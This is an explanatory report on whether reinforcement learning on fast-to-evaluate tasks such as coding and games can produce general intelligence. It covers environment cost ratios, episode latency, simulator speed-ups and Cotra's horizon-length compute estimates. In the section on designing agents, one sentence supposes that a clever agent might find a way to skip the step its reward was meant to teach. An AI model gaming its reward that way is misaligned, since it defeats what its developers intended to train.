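# Whether reinforcement learning on fast-to-evaluate tasks is enough for general intelligence

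## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, the *agent*, by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the program so that it does more of what scored well. The method needs many scored attempts, so it is most practical for tasks where attempts are quick. An agent can try coding puzzles a million times in a day, because a computer can run each attempt and check it against tests in about a second, and many computers can do this at once. It cannot make that many attempts at founding a company, because each one takes years to show whether it succeeded.

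Several of the largest AI organisations now aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Much of that work is more like running a company than solving a puzzle. This raises the question of whether an agent can become generally intelligent through reinforcement learning on *fast-to-evaluate tasks* alone, or whether it must also practise on *slow-to-evaluate tasks*. Fast-to-evaluate tasks, such as games, mathematics and programming with automatic tests, take little real time to run and score, and cost little beyond running the agent. A task is slow to evaluate if its outcome takes long to appear, or costs much more to simulate or grade than the agent costs to run. The usual examples are managing a firm, doing laboratory science and living among other agents.

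### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the *environment* responds with a new observation and a number, the *reward*. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent as only the part that makes decisions. Everything else belongs to the environment, including other agents and the agent's own body if it has one. An environment can therefore be a chessboard with an opponent, a folder of code with its tests, or a labour market. One complete attempt at a task, from the start to the final score, is an *episode* or rollout.

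The rule by which the agent turns observations into actions is its *policy*. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, so as to raise the reward it can expect. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, give the standard objective, which written out is

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

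Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The formula doesn't identify which actions earned the reward, and working that out is the *credit assignment problem*. The simplest solution is to run many episodes, make the actions in the better ones slightly more probable and the actions in the worse ones slightly less probable, and repeat. A good move in a lost game becomes less probable along with the blunder, so it takes many games to distinguish the two.

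In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander imagines an agent that starts with no knowledge and is asked arithmetic questions. When asked for 1 + 1, it returns a random string of letters and receives a reward of −1. After millions of such turns, it happens to answer 3 when asked for 2 + 1, and receives +1. Over billions more turns, it gradually works out what the environment rewards.

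Speed matters because an untrained agent may need many attempts before it has one success to learn from. Suppose it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If each attempt takes a second, a thousand copies working in parallel can make a million attempts in about seventeen minutes. If each takes three years, even a million copies in parallel need three years to produce one success and one adjustment of the policy. Feedback can be sparse in fast environments too. The game-playing program AlphaZero received a reward of 0 at every move of a game of Go until the last, and then +1 or −1. It could learn from so little feedback because it could play so many games. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers usually train in simulators, which can deliver billions of samples within a few hours, whereas for most tasks of interest training through real-world interaction is "highly costly, if not completely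 infeasible".

### Pretraining first, reinforcement second

Unlike Alexander's agent, present agents don't start from nothing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from 2018 to 2023 developers improved language models mainly by *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next word or word-fragment across an enormous amount of text. OpenAI scaled up this kind of training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, the emphasis has shifted to training pretrained models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. In that stage, the language model is the policy, the problem and the work so far are the observation, and each piece of text or command the model produces is an action. The reward is often a *verifiable reward*, a score that a computer calculates by checking whether the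 model's work passes a test or matches a known answer.

Pretraining raises the success rate used in the arithmetic above. A model trained on many textbooks may solve one problem in ten where an untrained network would solve one in a million, so reinforcement learning has successes to build on from the start. Pretraining also changes what "only" can mean in the question, because a pretrained agent has already learned from company histories, laboratory protocols and diplomats' memoirs before it practices any fast task. The remaining question is whether it also needs scored practice in slow environments.

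People disagree about how far pretraining on text can substitute for practice at a task. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do a wide range of tasks after such pretraining. In comments on Richard Ngo's essay *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a reviewer and Ngo both took this as a reason to think that the choice of environment matters less than they had supposed. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks pretraining on text helps little outside programming. He argues that a code repository contains the work itself, while the text about most other jobs consists of description, commentary and advice, and that training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Court transcripts and published proofs are also records of the work, so the contrast is too sharp, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for running a company.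 Silver and colleagues had made a related point about recorded data in general, which is that a large data set of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

### What counts as general intelligence

In this report, general intelligence means the ability to do or learn most of the cognitive work that people do, including tasks unlike those in training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term AGI similarly, for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Our definition includes the ability to learn because a newly hired manager who can't run the division on the first day still has general intelligence. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks of a kind absent from training, and most of the disagreement is about how much transfer training on fast-to-evaluate tasks can produce.

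A more formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, who identify an agent's intelligence with its performance averaged over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit of K(μ) halves the environment's weight in the sum. Nobody can compute K in general, so the measure is a theoretical standard rather than a practical test. An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, not on how long that program takes to run, so a slow environment counts as much as a fast one of equal complexity. A generally intelligent agent must therefore be able to succeed in slow environments, but the definition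 doesn't specify whether it must have trained in them.

Jiang and colleagues offer a more modest definition for comparing actual systems. Model A is more general than model B, relative to a given set of tasks, if A passes more of them and does at least as well as B on every other task that B passes. Under this definition, generality can increase by degrees, and we don't have to decide where AGI begins.

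### Three positions

One view is that fast tasks suffice if they are varied and hard enough. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) acknowledge that developers now tune models on narrow tasks and that the resulting skills deteriorate quickly outside them. But language models before GPT-3 had the same problem, they argue, and scale fixed it. They expect that training across thousands of diverse environments will likewise produce agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Their company, Mechanize, sells such environments. The analogy with GPT-3 is weakest on supply, because GPT-3's training text already existed and touched on nearly everything people write about, whereas somebody has to build each environment. Ngo uses the term "easy paths hypothesis" for the broader assumption that many different environments would lead to AGI without special design.

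Reed defends the opposite view, that some slow environments are necessary. He argues that agents become good at what they practise, that practice requires a source of problems, and that the only such source is "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". One reply is that a better algorithm might learn more from less data, but Reed answers that this does not help where the relevant data do not exist. Another is that developers might simulate the missing experience. Reed answers that the success of a product or a political campaign depends on the preferences of millions of people, who reveal them only by acting, so no simulator can include those preferences in advance.

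This last argument is strongest for markets and elections. It is weaker for chemistry, where there are no preferences to reveal and the obstacle is the precision of the simulation. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms or economies must run in real time wherever nobody can simulate them precisely. Reed is also arguing about superintelligence, a far higher standard than the median human, and most human managers cannot predict the market either.

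Jiang and colleagues deny that training in any fixed simulator can produce general intelligence, but their objection differs from Reed's. They object that the set of experiences is closed. For example, an assistant that learned to use the web in a frozen copy of it would fail on pages designed later. Their remedy is to keep discovering or inventing new environments at the edge of what the agent can do. An endless supply of new fast tasks might meet their objection, but it would not meet Reed's.

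An intermediate view is that an agent trained on fast tasks would need only a little slow experience to become generally intelligent. The agent would learn how to learn in fast environments, and would then need about as long in a new job as a capable person does, or less. Reed considers an extreme version, in which automated researchers confined to a datacentre devise a learning algorithm so efficient that it masters the outside world within moments of release. He objects that they could not tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The objection is fair, but it holds only if learning from fast problems differs in some important way from learning from real ones, which the other side denies.

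Because the definition includes the words "or learn", this intermediate view is close to the view that fast tasks suffice. If an agent can learn a slow job as readily as a person can, it was already generally intelligent before it started the job. The intermediate view differs from Reed's mainly in the amount of experience involved, which is a few months on the job for one agent rather than years of deployment throughout the economy.

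### Which environment?

*Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, defends a bolder thesis, that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recall where it hid them, and social skill to mislead thieves. The same could hold for an odd reward, such as +1 for each round pebble collected. An agent maximising that reward may eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and build a corporation that gathers pebbles. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent, placed in a rich environment, will in practice develop general intelligence.

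The conjecture therefore depends on what counts as a "rich" environment. The pebble collector has to learn persuasion only because there are people within reach of its beach. In Go, which the paper calls a simple environment, the same principle produced only a superb Go player. The paper says that the emergence of some form of intelligence does not depend on the specifics of the environment. Yet its examples of richness come from the natural and human worlds, which are slow, and in its formal set-up the environment keeps running while the agent thinks, just as a lion attacks whether or not its prey has reached a decision. The paper also gives no guarantee about how much experience would be necessary. So the conjecture favours training on fast tasks only if somebody can make an environment that is both rich and fast.

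Alexander's reply takes up this point using the ability to design reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so an AGI should be able to do it too. Alexander sketches an environment that would reward it, in which a parent agent must write the code of a child agent in a set number of keystrokes, together with a proof that the code is an agent. The parent's reward is a measure of how good the child is. The child's quality is hard to measure, however. Legg and Hutter's measure is incomputable, and Alexander doubts that running today's best agents against one of the substitutes would produce impressive children. Genewein and colleagues list a similar gap, the lack of rapidly scalable feedback on *general* intelligence, among the possible bottlenecks beyond AGI.

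Another difficulty is that designing agents can be slow to evaluate, even though it happens entirely inside computers. Testing how well a child agent learns requires letting it learn, which took billions of turns in Alexander's own arithmetic example. A single episode for the parent may therefore contain the child's entire training.

The conjecture could still be true, because the ability to design agents might transfer from programming and mathematics even if no environment rewards it directly. Alexander accepts that this ability might arise as a step towards some other reward, but asks how anyone could know in advance that a clever agent would not find a way to skip that step.

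### Possible, affordable, actual

Alexander also distinguishes a path to AGI in principle from one that is practical for humans. This distinction is useful but needs one more division, because people who argue about fast tasks often conflate three claims.

The weakest claim is that some amount of training on fast tasks, however vast, would produce general intelligence. A stronger claim is that developers could afford the amount required. That depends on what it costs to simulate and grade each episode, and on how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has improved the model, a quantity the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the "effective horizon length". The conjecture in *Reward is enough* does not include this stronger claim, because it gives no guarantee about how much experience is needed. The last claim is a prediction that developers will in fact reach AGI this way.

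Evidence for or against one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. Reed argues that certain abilities are impossible to acquire without real practice. But part of his evidence is that an engineer at Mechanize spends a week building each environment to fix a single observed failure, which shows what developers now find worth paying for, not what a much larger and more varied set of fast tasks would do. The prediction can also fail while both of the other claims hold. Once customers use agents in offices and laboratories, their ordinary work will produce records of slow experience, and developers with access to those records will have good reason to train on them even if fast tasks would have been enough. If the first AGI learns partly from such records, that alone will not prove that they were necessary.

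## What makes an environment costly to evaluate

Four things would make it slow or expensive to evaluate an agent learning to run an online shop by reinforcement learning. A simulator would have to compute how the shop responds to each decision, such as how many people buy at a new price. Some results would take weeks no matter how many computers the developer had, because customers take that long to return products. The agent itself would have to run, perhaps making thousands of decisions before the year's accounts closed. A person or program would also have to grade the year's results, which is easy if the grade is the profit but much harder if the developer also cares whether the business is in good shape.

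A task can be easy to evaluate in one of these ways and hard in another. Forecasting next month's inflation requires no simulator, and grading the forecast takes a single subtraction, but the grade isn't available for a month. An agent that proves theorems doesn't have to wait for outside events, but it may write hundreds of pages before it finds a proof that a checker accepts. More computers help with all of these difficulties except the wait, so it makes sense to treat the wait separately.

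### The cost ratio

The other three costs fit into a formula. Suppose an episode has T steps. At each step, running the agent costs a and computing the environment's response costs e. Grading the finished episode costs g. The *cost ratio* is then

(Te + g) / (Ta) = e/a + g/(Ta)

At a ratio of 1, the environment and the grader together cost as much as the agent. When the ratio is well below 1, even a free environment would barely reduce the total cost. As the right-hand side shows, longer episodes spread the cost of grading over more steps but don't change e/a.

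The ratio of the environment's computation to the agent's depends as much on the agent as on the environment. A neural network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter each time it processes an input, so a game-playing network with a million parameters performs about 2 million operations per action. If the emulator that runs the game needs 10 million operations per step, the ratio is 5, and the emulator accounts for five-sixths of the computation. If a language model with 100 billion parameters plays the same game and writes 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before each move, it performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per action, and the ratio falls to one in 20 million. The emulator's operations cost more than the network's because they run on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs). But even if each one cost ten thousand times as much, the emulator would add only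 0.05% to the bill.

Grading can make even a large model look cheap. When the task is to improve a machine-learning program, the grader may have to train a network with that program to find out how good it is, and even a small training run might take 10¹⁸ operations. That is as much as 5,000 of the large model's actions. If the model took 50 actions to write the program, the ratio is 100. For episodes of 1,000 actions, the ratios are:

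| | Small network, 2 × 10⁶ operations per action | Large language model, 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per action |
|---|---|---|
| Game emulator (10⁷ operations per step, free grading) | 5 | 0.00000005 |
| Grading by a training run (10¹⁸ operations, free simulation) | 500,000,000 | 5 |

As developers train larger models that reason for longer, they can use environments that would once have used up the whole budget. Training can still be expensive, because the ratio of environment cost to agent cost also falls when the agent gets more expensive. The ratio rises again if the same agent becomes cheaper to run.

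The formula simplifies by treating a as constant. A language-model agent has to read the environment's replies as well as write its own moves, and the record of the episode grows with every step. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters on two simple interactive tasks, and 77% and 86% of the tokens the models processed were read rather than written. Storing earlier computations saves much of this work, but later steps in a long episode still tend to take more computation than early ones.

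### What an episode costs

The best-known dollar estimate for frontier models comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize's founders (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They expected that a single attempt at a training task would soon take 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, Grok 4's price at the time, each attempt would cost $7.50. With 64 attempts, a task would cost $480 per training run. If developers used the task in five runs, its total compute cost would be $2,400.

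Erdil and colleagues, who sell environments, use the $2,400 figure to argue that developers should spend more on each one. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, repeat the figure and compare it with the $200 to $2,000 that their interviewees gave as the usual price of a task, but they don't estimate it independently. The figure was a forecast, and at the 100,000 tokens per attempt that Mechanize was seeing in August 2025, the same arithmetic gives $480 over a task's lifetime. It also values computing at the retail price, on the grounds that a developer could have sold it to customers instead, but the developer's own costs are probably lower.

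If the agent costs roughly $7.50 per episode, the environment can run on an ordinary processor core, at a few cents an hour, for more than a hundred hours before the ratio reaches 1. Half an hour of grading by an expert who charges $100 an hour would bring the ratio to almost 7, and a $5,000 laboratory experiment would bring it above 600. For an agent this expensive, almost any environment that runs on an ordinary computer is cheap to evaluate, but environments that need people or laboratories are still expensive.

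Published measurements mostly show that producing episodes takes up most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) collects results in which it takes roughly 70%, 85% or over 90% of each training step, with the rest spent mainly on updating the network. In *PEARL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learning to fix software bugs spent 81.8% of its training time on episodes, even with four times as many GPUs for that stage as for the updates. These figures don't isolate the time spent on the environment, because producing an episode includes all the agent's own reasoning and writing, which is nearly all of the work on a mathematics problem.

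*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that reads descriptions of software tools, such as those of an airline's booking system, and builds a mock version from a database and some Python functions. A second language model plays the customer. Grading is trivial, because the reward is 1 if the database ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise. For every unit of time the environment took, the language model being trained took 6.04. That figure includes updates to the network, which the cost ratio leaves out. If updates took 30% of the total time, about the most that would fit the measurements by Gao and colleagues, the ratio of environment time to model time for producing episodes alone would be nearer 1 to 4.

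Most of the environment's share was time spent waiting for the simulated customer to reply. Cai and colleagues describe running the tools as "virtually free". The slow part of this environment was therefore the other agent, and the same is true of any task that involves dealing with others. If an environment contains one other agent that is as large as the learner and generates as much text, e is about equal to a and the ratio is about 1. With ten such agents the ratio is about 10, unless they are all copies of the learner and the developer trains on the experience of every copy.

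Coding environments can take a larger share of the time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed agents on 144 software tasks and found that the model's reasoning took only 40–45% of the total. Setting up the container, an isolated virtual workspace for the agent, took 31–48%, and running tools took 13–24%. For one of the two models studied, most of the tool time went to running tests. Overall, the environment took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as the reasoning. The ratio would be lower for monetary cost, since a container mostly uses cheap processors and developers can often prepare containers before the agent needs them. The environment's share varies greatly with the task. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports that searching a document collection took 81–83% of the time in one question-answering system, whereas the language model took about 88% in another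 tool-using system.

### Making simulators faster

Before language models, the simulator often took up most of the running time in reinforcement learning. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) puts its typical share at 50–90%. This affected which environments researchers chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) compared eight simulators of three-dimensional spaces and found that two of the realistic ones ran at little more than 10 frames per second on one processor core, while a simulator based on the game Doom ran at over 3,000. The team chose the Doom simulator because a slower one would have left their GPU idle, waiting for data.

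Specialists used to spend months rewriting a single simulator for speed. Karten and colleagues had a coding agent do it. The agent translates the simulator into a faster version piece by piece, testing each piece alone and then in combination. It then plays whole episodes in the old and new versions, with the same random numbers and the same actions, and compares every step. Finally, the researchers train a policy in each version and try it in the other. On a simulated running robot, an agent that could compare only whole episodes failed after 42 attempts because it couldn't trace the errors to mistakes such as a wrong sign in one of the forces. With tests of the separate pieces, it succeeded in five attempts.

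Rewriting five environments cost between $0.05 and about $6 each, although the highest figure is extrapolated from part of the job. The speedups varied widely. Training on a Game Boy emulator became only 1.5 times faster, and the rewritten running robot only matched the speed of a version that Google's engineers had already optimised. Training on Pokémon battles became about 22,000 times faster, going from 681 steps per second to 15.2 million. With a network of 200 million parameters, the rewritten single-agent environments took at most 4% of training time, partly because such a large network takes up more of that time itself, as in the emulator example above.

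The method only works when there is a program or a complete set of rules to copy. Karten and colleagues built one of their environments, a card game, from rules published on the web. They warn that environments with network calls or physical hardware may need extra engineering, and nobody has the full rules for a market or a cell culture. For games and existing software, though, simulation speed now looks like a minor obstacle.

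### Throughput and latency

The Pokémon result also shows that this kind of speed-up can raise *throughput*, the number of steps or episodes finished in a given time, without reducing *latency*, the real time between an action and the score that depends on it. The original program, a server for human players, ran 21,000 steps per second in a single process. The new one runs about 65,000 battles in parallel on a GPU and reaches 500 million steps per second with agents that choose moves at random. Each battle therefore advances by fewer than 8,000 steps per second, so latency did not improve and may have got worse.

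Long episodes slow down reinforcement learning, even when many run in parallel. This hardly matters for a Pokémon battle, which is over in an instant. But each update should learn from what the latest version of the agent does, so the agent has to finish some episodes before the next update. If a training run needs 1,000 sequential updates and an episode lasts an hour, the run takes at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. If an episode lasts a month, the run takes at least 83 years. Running more episodes in parallel would make each update more reliable, and the run might then need fewer updates, but each episode would still take a month.

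Agents can cause latency too. According to *SortedRL* (2026), a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters typically needs 15–20 minutes to produce one batch of episodes, so 1,000 updates would take ten to fourteen days even if the environment answered instantly. The slowest episode sets the pace. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Heddle*, write the time for a batch as

max over episodes of (queueing time + tokens × time per token × slowdown from sharing the hardware + tool time)

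Gao and colleagues found that the slowest episode took over four times as long as the median one. They also found that three-quarters of episodes finished within the first 30% of the batch's time, after which many GPUs stood idle. If an episode has to wait three weeks for a factory to deliver a part, the whole batch takes at least three weeks.

Developers usually avoid this wait by training *asynchronously*, which means they keep updating the agent while older versions of it are still working through their episodes. The data are then stale, because they record what an earlier version did. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains that a strict limit on staleness makes the system wait, while a loose one lets the data drift away from the current agent. In *GAC* (2026), a method of correcting for staleness brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 53.7% on a set of reasoning tests with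 data about 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% with fresh data. At 32 updates, training with a standard algorithm collapsed, while training with the correction remained stable.

If training on month-long episodes worked with the same lag, a developer could make 32 updates a month and finish 1,000 in about two years and seven months instead of 83 years. That assumption is very uncertain, since these experiments used reasoning problems that take minutes. Still, the hard minimum is the length of one episode, not 83 years, because there is no final score to learn from until the first episode ends.

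Some delays exist only because a programmer added them. In two widely used set-ups for training agents to operate a computer, the program pauses for two seconds after every action to let the screen settle. *cua-speedrun* (2026) found that in one of them, fixed pauses made up 2.1 of the 2.8 seconds that a mouse click took. The program could instead check whether the screen had changed and move on. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) gives a less hopeful picture of graphical interfaces in general, with each step taking 0.5 to 2 seconds even on artificial web pages. It notes that running parallel copies mainly hides such delays rather than removing them. Engineers can reduce or work around a two-second delay, but they can't do much about the time that bacteria take to grow or that a customer takes to decide whether to renew a contract.

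### Are rich simulated worlds cheap beside an AGI?

Jacob Cannell thinks a simulated world rich enough to train general intelligence would be affordable. In his essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he proposes raising AI agents in simulated worlds to test, before anyone releases them, whether they care about one another. He writes in a footnote that the cost of simulating the environment "is small compared to the cost of the AGI within".

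His main reason is that the simulator only has to compute what somebody is looking at, and only in as much detail as they can see. Video games already work this way. The computation required then grows with the number of observers and hardly at all with the size of the world. Cannell adds that the physics doesn't have to be exact, because an intelligent agent learns the rules of whatever world it grows up in. A first version could be a text adventure run by a language model, a later one might resemble Minecraft, and the most detailed would look like the real world. His agents would also start with an architecture modelled on the brain, so nobody would have to simulate the environment in which brains evolved, which might take far more computation.

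Cannell's own figures make it possible to check the claim. He expects an early AGI to need 100 to 1,000 GPUs, and thinks that a cluster of 1,000 could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at once, provided they share most of their memory. Each agent then uses the equivalent of one to ten GPUs. A world like Minecraft needs a small fraction of one GPU per player, so the claim is clearly right there. A photorealistic game can keep a whole GPU busy for a single player, so the simulation would use between 0.1 and 1 times as much compute as the agent. The upper end isn't small, but it would at most double the total compute. The text adventure's simulator is itself a language model, so it could use about as much compute as the agent if the two are the same size, even though a text adventure sounds like the version that needs the least.

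The claim holds up fairly well on cost but barely addresses latency. Cannell doubts that GPUs will run a brain-sized AGI much faster than real time, so an agent in his world would take about as long to grow up as a person does. He suggests running 100 copies of an agent in 100 parallel worlds and merging what they learn, which would let it learn almost 100 times faster. Twenty years' worth of experience would then take about ten weeks. But each copy would have lived through only ten weeks, so none would have seen how a decision turned out ten years later. Merging is therefore fine for learning short tasks, such as building a shelter, but much less useful for learning long ones, such as founding a city.

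The claim also covers only worlds in which the details don't matter. Approximate physics is good enough for producing an agent that can learn, since one consistent world may serve as well as another. It is not good enough for Reed's example of a product launch, or for a drug trial, where the result depends on molecular details that a game engine would leave out. No one knows how to write a simulator accurate enough for those tasks, and running one could take far more compute than running the agent. Training in an approximate world therefore helps produce general intelligence only if what the agent learns there transfers to tasks that depend on details the simulator left out.

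## Theory: how training cost grows when feedback comes late

When feedback comes late, an agent must run longer before each score, so each score takes more compute. The score may also be less informative, because it reflects more decisions and more luck. Theorists have tried to work out how quickly these two effects increase the compute needed for training. Their answers help us judge whether a developer could afford to train on slow tasks, even with a free and perfect simulator.

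### Effective horizon length

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimate depends heavily on the *effective horizon length* of the training problem, which is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell with reasonable confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

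Cotra measures experience in *subjective seconds*. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, according to Epoch AI's guide to her report. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that reads 3,500 words a second gets through about a thousand subjective seconds in that time. Time when the agent isn't running doesn't count, so an agent that spends ten minutes forecasting next month's inflation uses ten minutes of experience, even though the latency is a month. Effective horizon length also differs from the time horizon that METR (2026), which tests AI models, reports for finished models. METR's time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

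The horizon is short when a model gets a precise score for everything it does. In pretraining, each new word shows how good the last prediction was. Sparse scores make the horizon longer. A model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence has to read the whole sentence to get one score, so Epoch AI suggests that the horizon might be the length of the sentence. Delayed consequences also make the horizon longer. If a shop switches to a cheap but unreliable supplier, the first week's accounts will look good, and only later ones will show the damage. The early accounts are a biased signal, meaning they are wrong on average and not just imprecise, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

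Randomness can lengthen the horizon even more than delay does. Suppose episode scores have a standard deviation of σ, and a change to the model raises the average score by d. It then takes about 8(σ/d)² episodes with each version before the difference in average scores is twice its standard error. If factors outside the agent's control give a shop's yearly profit a standard deviation of $20,000, detecting a $2,000 improvement takes 800 simulated years with each version. Rare but important cases cause the same problem. If one order in 100,000 is a serious fraud, testing a change that affects only how the agent handles fraud takes at least several hundred thousand orders.

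### The compute formula

Cotra estimates the computation needed for training as

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, so one useful sample of experience takes F × H operations. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α samples. Cotra bases the constants K and α on measurements of how much data existing networks of different sizes need.

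Her central estimate of F for a transformative model is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain, and her central estimate of P is 3 × 10¹⁴. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which she uses in a worked example, the model would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. Rounding that down to 10¹⁴ makes the effect of the horizon easy to see:

| Effective horizon length | H in subjective seconds | Operations needed for training |
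|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 | 10³⁰ |
| One day | 86,400 | 8.6 × 10³⁴ |
| One month | 2.6 million | 2.6 × 10³⁶ |

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that pretraining for OpenAI's o3 model took about 10²⁵ operations, so even the one-second horizon would take 100,000 times as much computation. But Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra expected an improvement of 30% a year. Six years at the faster rate would divide every figure in the table by about 700, instead of about 5 at Cotra's rate. The ratios between the rows would stay the same, so a month-long horizon would still take 2.6 million times as much computation as a one-second horizon.

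Cotra calls the horizon H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. Her median estimates are about 10³¹ operations if horizons are short (around half a minute), 3 × 10³⁴ if they are medium (around nine hours) and 10³⁸ if they are long (around a year). She gives these cases weights of 15%, 30% and 20%, and assigns most of the remaining weight to other methods, such as counting the computation done by evolution.

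Cotra takes long horizons seriously mainly because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The training algorithms she knew of were much less efficient. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 practised for 7,000 subjective years, whereas professional players train for a few. She guesses that the solution is *meta-learning*, in which an inefficient training algorithm produces a model with its own, more efficient way of learning. But finding out which of two models learns faster requires letting both learn, so each sample has to contain a whole period of learning. Natural selection presumably shaped animals' ability to learn over generations lasting months or years, and Cotra takes horizons of that length as a naive starting point. Alexander's parent agents face the same difficulty, because their episodes would have to contain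 a child agent's entire training.

Cotra's small example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. The formula then gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. With a one-second horizon, training would have cost about $56,000.

### Evidence for the formula

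Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the idea that a task's horizon length, or how long feedback takes to arrive, predicts how much computation it takes to learn the task. If the idea is right, learning to run a company could take up to 100 million times as much computation as learning to balance a pole on one's hand, because the feedback takes months or years instead of a fraction of a second.

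Epoch judged the theoretical support to be weakly positive. Some results in statistical learning theory imply that a model needs data in proportion to its number of parameters, which would make α equal to 1, but researchers dispute whether those results apply to large neural networks. The measured exponents often differ widely, and many are probably wrong, even though leading teams ran the experiments. The most careful measurement, on language models, gave 1. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 while holding K fixed would multiply the number of samples for Cotra's model by nearly 800, so uncertainty about α makes it hard to isolate the effect of the horizon.

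One theoretical argument for the hypothesis rests on how random variation accumulates. Suppose an agent sets a shop's prices each day, each day's profit varies randomly by $100, and a better price adds $10 on the day. If the training algorithm judges each price by that day's profit, it needs about 100 decisions before the error in the average is as small as the effect. If it judges each price by the total profit over 100 days, the random variation rises to $1,000, because independent variations add up as the square root of their number, and the algorithm needs 10,000 decisions. The amount of experience needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of days that contribute to the score. The number of episodes doesn't have to grow, because 10,000 decisions make only 100 episodes of 100 days each.

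In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this effect nearly in isolation. Their agent saw a series of unrelated handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for each one it named correctly. They varied how far back the training algorithm credited each reward by setting the discount factor to γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon. At h = 1, each answer was credited only with its own reward. At h = 256, the highest value they tried, each answer was also credited with hundreds of later rewards that it had not affected.

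The horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the scaling law, not its exponent. The number of samples was roughly the sum of a fixed part, which the agent needed to recognise digits at all, and a part proportional to the horizon length h. Lengthening the horizon therefore increases the number of samples by less than Cotra's simple multiplication implies, at least while the fixed part is larger. However, the agent in this experiment received a reward immediately after every answer. A task with sparse rewards could require considerably more samples.

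Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on Dota 2 and several simpler video games. For a given compute budget, the best model was consistently smaller than in language or image modelling, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. This is expected if each parameter needs more experience. The researchers think longer horizons explain the smaller sizes, though differences in network architecture could also explain them.

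The computation needed for training in a single environment can be quite predictable. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) reports laws for two games, Starpilot and Craftax, that accurately predicted training runs using up to 100 times as much computation as the small experiments. Fitting such a law requires many small training runs, which is easy in a fast game, but in an environment with month-long episodes even the small runs would take years.

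### Long episodes need not mean more episodes

Other theoretical work seems at first to contradict Cotra. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must grow at least in proportion to their length. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved this with an algorithm for which the number of episodes depends on the number of steps, T, only through log T. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles log T, which raises the paper's bound at most about eightfold.

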